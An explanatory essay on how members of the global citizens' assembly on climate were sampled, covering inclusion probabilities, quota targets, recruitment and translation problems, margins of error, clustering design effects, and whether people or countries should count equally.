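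Drawing places first and people second is an example of multi-stage sampling, which removes the need for a list of everyone. Suppose the organisers draw K places out of a world of N people, in proportion to population, and then b people at random in each place. If place j has N_j inhabitants, the inclusion probability of each is

K · (N_j/N) · (b/N_j) = K · b/N

A place's chance of being drawn is proportional to its population, N_j, and each resident's chance of then being picked is 1/N_j. N_j cancels when the two are multiplied, so a villager has the same chance of selection as someone in Shanghai. With 100 places, one member from each and a world population of 7.8 billion, that chance is 1 in 78 million.

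The members came from 49 countries, with 18 each from China and India and 5 from the United States. They closely matched the targets for most of the quotas.

| | Target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Aged 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never went to school, or left before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left education at 20 or later | 16% | 21% |
| Climate change is a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |
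| Climate change is not a global crisis | 33.1% | 32% |

Curato and colleagues give the source of the attitude targets only as "UNDP Data". Setting aside 8 percent for people who don't know and dividing the rest 64 to 36, as in the 2021 Peoples' Climate Vote, gives exactly those targets, so they almost certainly come from that poll. Any skew among the game players it surveyed would then have carried over to the assembly. If the poll overstated belief in a climate emergency by 10 points, believers got about nine seats too many.

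The recruitment question may also have measured opinion poorly. Although 32 members had said there was no crisis, the evaluators found no climate denial in the discussions. Many of the members they interviewed felt they knew too little about climate change, which would have made the question hard to answer meaningfully. Someone could also want strong action but object to the word "crisis".

### Recruitment, language and internet access

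The formula for equal chances assumes that the hosts picked local people at random. The organisers write in *The Core Assembly*, a page on the Global Assembly's website, that the hosts mostly talked to people on the street or knocked on doors, to avoid favouring people with a phone or a formal address. But Curato and colleagues heard that pandemic rules prevented door-knocking in many places. One Latin American host thought it too dangerous to approach strangers, and hosts under authoritarian governments found it hard to invite strangers to a political event. The Assembly's rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and member, but some members were their host's friends or had worked with them in civil society organisations.

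The table shows none of this. A host's acquaintances can fill the quotas for age and schooling and still be better connected than their neighbours, or more used to campaigning. Curato and colleagues accept that in a close-knit community a host may have no strangers to choose from.

The assembly's common language was English, and 64 percent of the members needed a translator. Some translators had to reduce a long story to one sentence. One South Asian member, who understood Hindi, noticed that the man translating for a female member was giving opinions she had not expressed. In a vote this would be a measurement error, because some of the recorded views would be the translators' even if the members represented the world well.

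All the meetings were online. Most of the members the evaluators interviewed had trouble with their internet connection, but the evaluators had deliberately chosen disadvantaged members, so the share among all 100 was probably lower. Hosts lent out tablets and kept their offices open at night. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to join each session from the next village, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Only two members left before the end, according to the Global Assembly's guide for facilitators. Poor connections seem to have kept members from taking part in discussions more often than they made members leave the assembly.

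### How much a small world sample can show

In a random sample of 100 people, a group that makes up 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting no seat. Japan and Mexico each have more people than that, but neither got a seat in the Global Assembly's 2021 draw, while Singapore, with 0.07 percent of the world's population, did. Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most affected by climate change, also got no seats.

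For a random sample of 100 people, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 10 points. If 55 percent of humanity favoured a proposal, fewer than half of the sample would favour it about 13 percent of the time. Quotas reduce this risk only to the extent that opinion on the proposal varies with age, education and the other quota characteristics.

A larger assembly would have done better, and supporters of a successor at first planned one. Democracy Without Borders reported a plan for 300 members, and CarbonCopy a later plan for 150. The successor, the Global Assembly on Food and Climate, had 105 members from more than 60 countries, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*.

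| Members | Margin of error | Chance that a 1% group has no seat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (2021) | ±9.8 points | 37% |
| 105 (2026) | ±9.6 points | 35% |
| 150 (planned) | ±8.0 points | 22% |
| 300 (planned) | ±5.7 points | 5% |

The organisers drew the locations by lot in September 2025, and the hosts were to find 5 to 10 candidates at each (Global Citizens' Assembly, *The Civic Assembly*). After a second draw in January 2026, the members met from 17 January to 14 March. Their 22 calls to action were presented to policymakers and journalists during London Climate Action Week that June (Mehr Demokratie, *Climate and food from a global perspective*). The assembly is meant to become permanent. At the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, the Brazilian presidency launched a "Citizens' Track" to connect the assembly with thousands of local ones (PR Newswire, *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens'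 Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making*, 2025).

For a survey, it is cheaper to interview more people in each place than to add places. The drawback is that neighbours tend to resemble one another, so each extra interview in the same place adds less information. Let σ² be the variance of one answer and c the correlation between the answers of two people from the same place. The sum of b answers from one place contains b variances of σ² and b(b − 1) covariances of cσ². Dividing by b² gives

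variance of the place's average = (σ²/b) · (1 + (b − 1)c)

The last bracket is the design effect, which here comes from clustering instead of weighting. With 20 interviews per place and a correlation of 0.05, the effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. A survey of 2,000 people in 100 places is then only as precise as a random sample of about 1,030.

Interviewing 100 people in each of those places would raise the total to 10,000 interviews, but they would be worth only about 1,680 independent ones. Interviews in 100 places could never be worth more than 100/0.05, or 2,000, independent interviews, however many people were interviewed. Spreading the original 2,000 interviews over 400 places would make them worth about 1,670. The Global Assembly took one person from each place, so it lost no precision to clustering, but it had to find a host for every member.

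### People whom nobody reached

The 2024 poll is described as representing 87 percent of the world's population, a figure that counts everyone in the 77 countries it covered. About a quarter of all people are under 15, too young for the poll. If four in five of the rest have a mobile phone, which is roughly the ownership rate estimated by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, GeoPoll could have reached only about 52 percent of humanity (0.87 × 0.75 × 0.8). The agency also estimates that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

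A telephone poll could not select people without a phone, and the game poll could not select people without a smartphone. The assembly's method has an advantage here, because a host who knocks on doors can find both groups and provide them with an internet connection.

Governments keep other people out of reach. North Korea's government allows no independent polling. Some of the Global Assembly's regional partners worked under authoritarian governments, where official approval for an online event of this kind takes at least a year. Even where pollsters can operate, people may be cautious about what they say. In 2024, 81 percent of respondents in Saudi Arabia told a caller that their country was doing well on climate change, the highest share in any country polled, but the poll can't show how many of them were being candid.

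Increasing the number of languages from 17 to 87 must have brought in many people, though people around the world speak about 7,000. Someone whose first language is missing can take part only if they also know one of the 87. The 2021 poll accepted answers from children but treated everyone under 18 as 15 to 17, so a child of 12 could represent older teenagers. The 2024 poll excluded everyone under 15.

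### Equal weight for people or for countries

Even a perfect sample of the world doesn't settle whether each person or each country should count equally. The Global Assembly drew its places by population, which gave China and India 36 of the 100 seats. If all 49 countries had counted equally, those two would have had 4 percent of the total weight, and one person from Singapore would have counted as much as about 250 people from India.

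The case for giving each person equal weight is that where someone was born should not affect how much their view counts. Giving each country equal weight reflects the fact that states sign climate agreements and have to carry them out, so a proposal that is popular in a few huge countries may fail if most governments reject it. Small nations also have almost no influence on the result when each person counts equally. In the 2021 poll, 74 percent of respondents in Belize, Fiji and Trinidad and Tobago considered climate change an emergency, but the three countries have fewer than 3 million people between them, so their answers moved the global figure by less than a hundredth of a point.

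Weighting by person can greatly reduce precision when the interviews are spread evenly over countries. If GeoPoll had done the same number in each of the 77 countries, China and India would have supplied 2.6 percent of the interviews but would have needed about 41 percent of the weight. By the formula used for the Xbox poll, the design effect would be above six, so 73,000 interviews would have the precision of about 11,000 at most. That is still plenty for a global average, so an organiser with enough interviews in each country can publish both totals. If the totals favour different options, more interviews won't resolve the conflict, and someone has to decide which total counts.

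### Everyone affected

Curato and colleagues note that drawing places by population broadly satisfies the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For climate change, the principle supports making the whole world the target population, since one country's emissions warm every other country.

The main objection to the principle is that it is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose an assembly on food is choosing between a tax on imported beef and a rule about school lunches at home. The tax would affect Brazilian ranchers, but the lunch rule hardly would, so the organisers would need to know the outcome before deciding whom to invite. They could instead invite everyone any option might affect, but deciding who sets the options also affects people. If every possible option counts, nearly everyone in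 the world gains a say in nearly every decision. This is a fairly small problem for climate change, because almost everyone is affected whatever the assembly decides.

But people are not affected equally. Curato and colleagues suggest considering a different principle, giving the most say to those most deeply affected, and making sure that the places hit hardest by extreme weather are included. The inclusion of Pacific islanders would then not depend on chance. But before the assembly met, someone would have to judge how deeply each group is affected. A coal miner in Poland who expects to lose his job because of the assembly's proposals could also claim extra seats for people like him.
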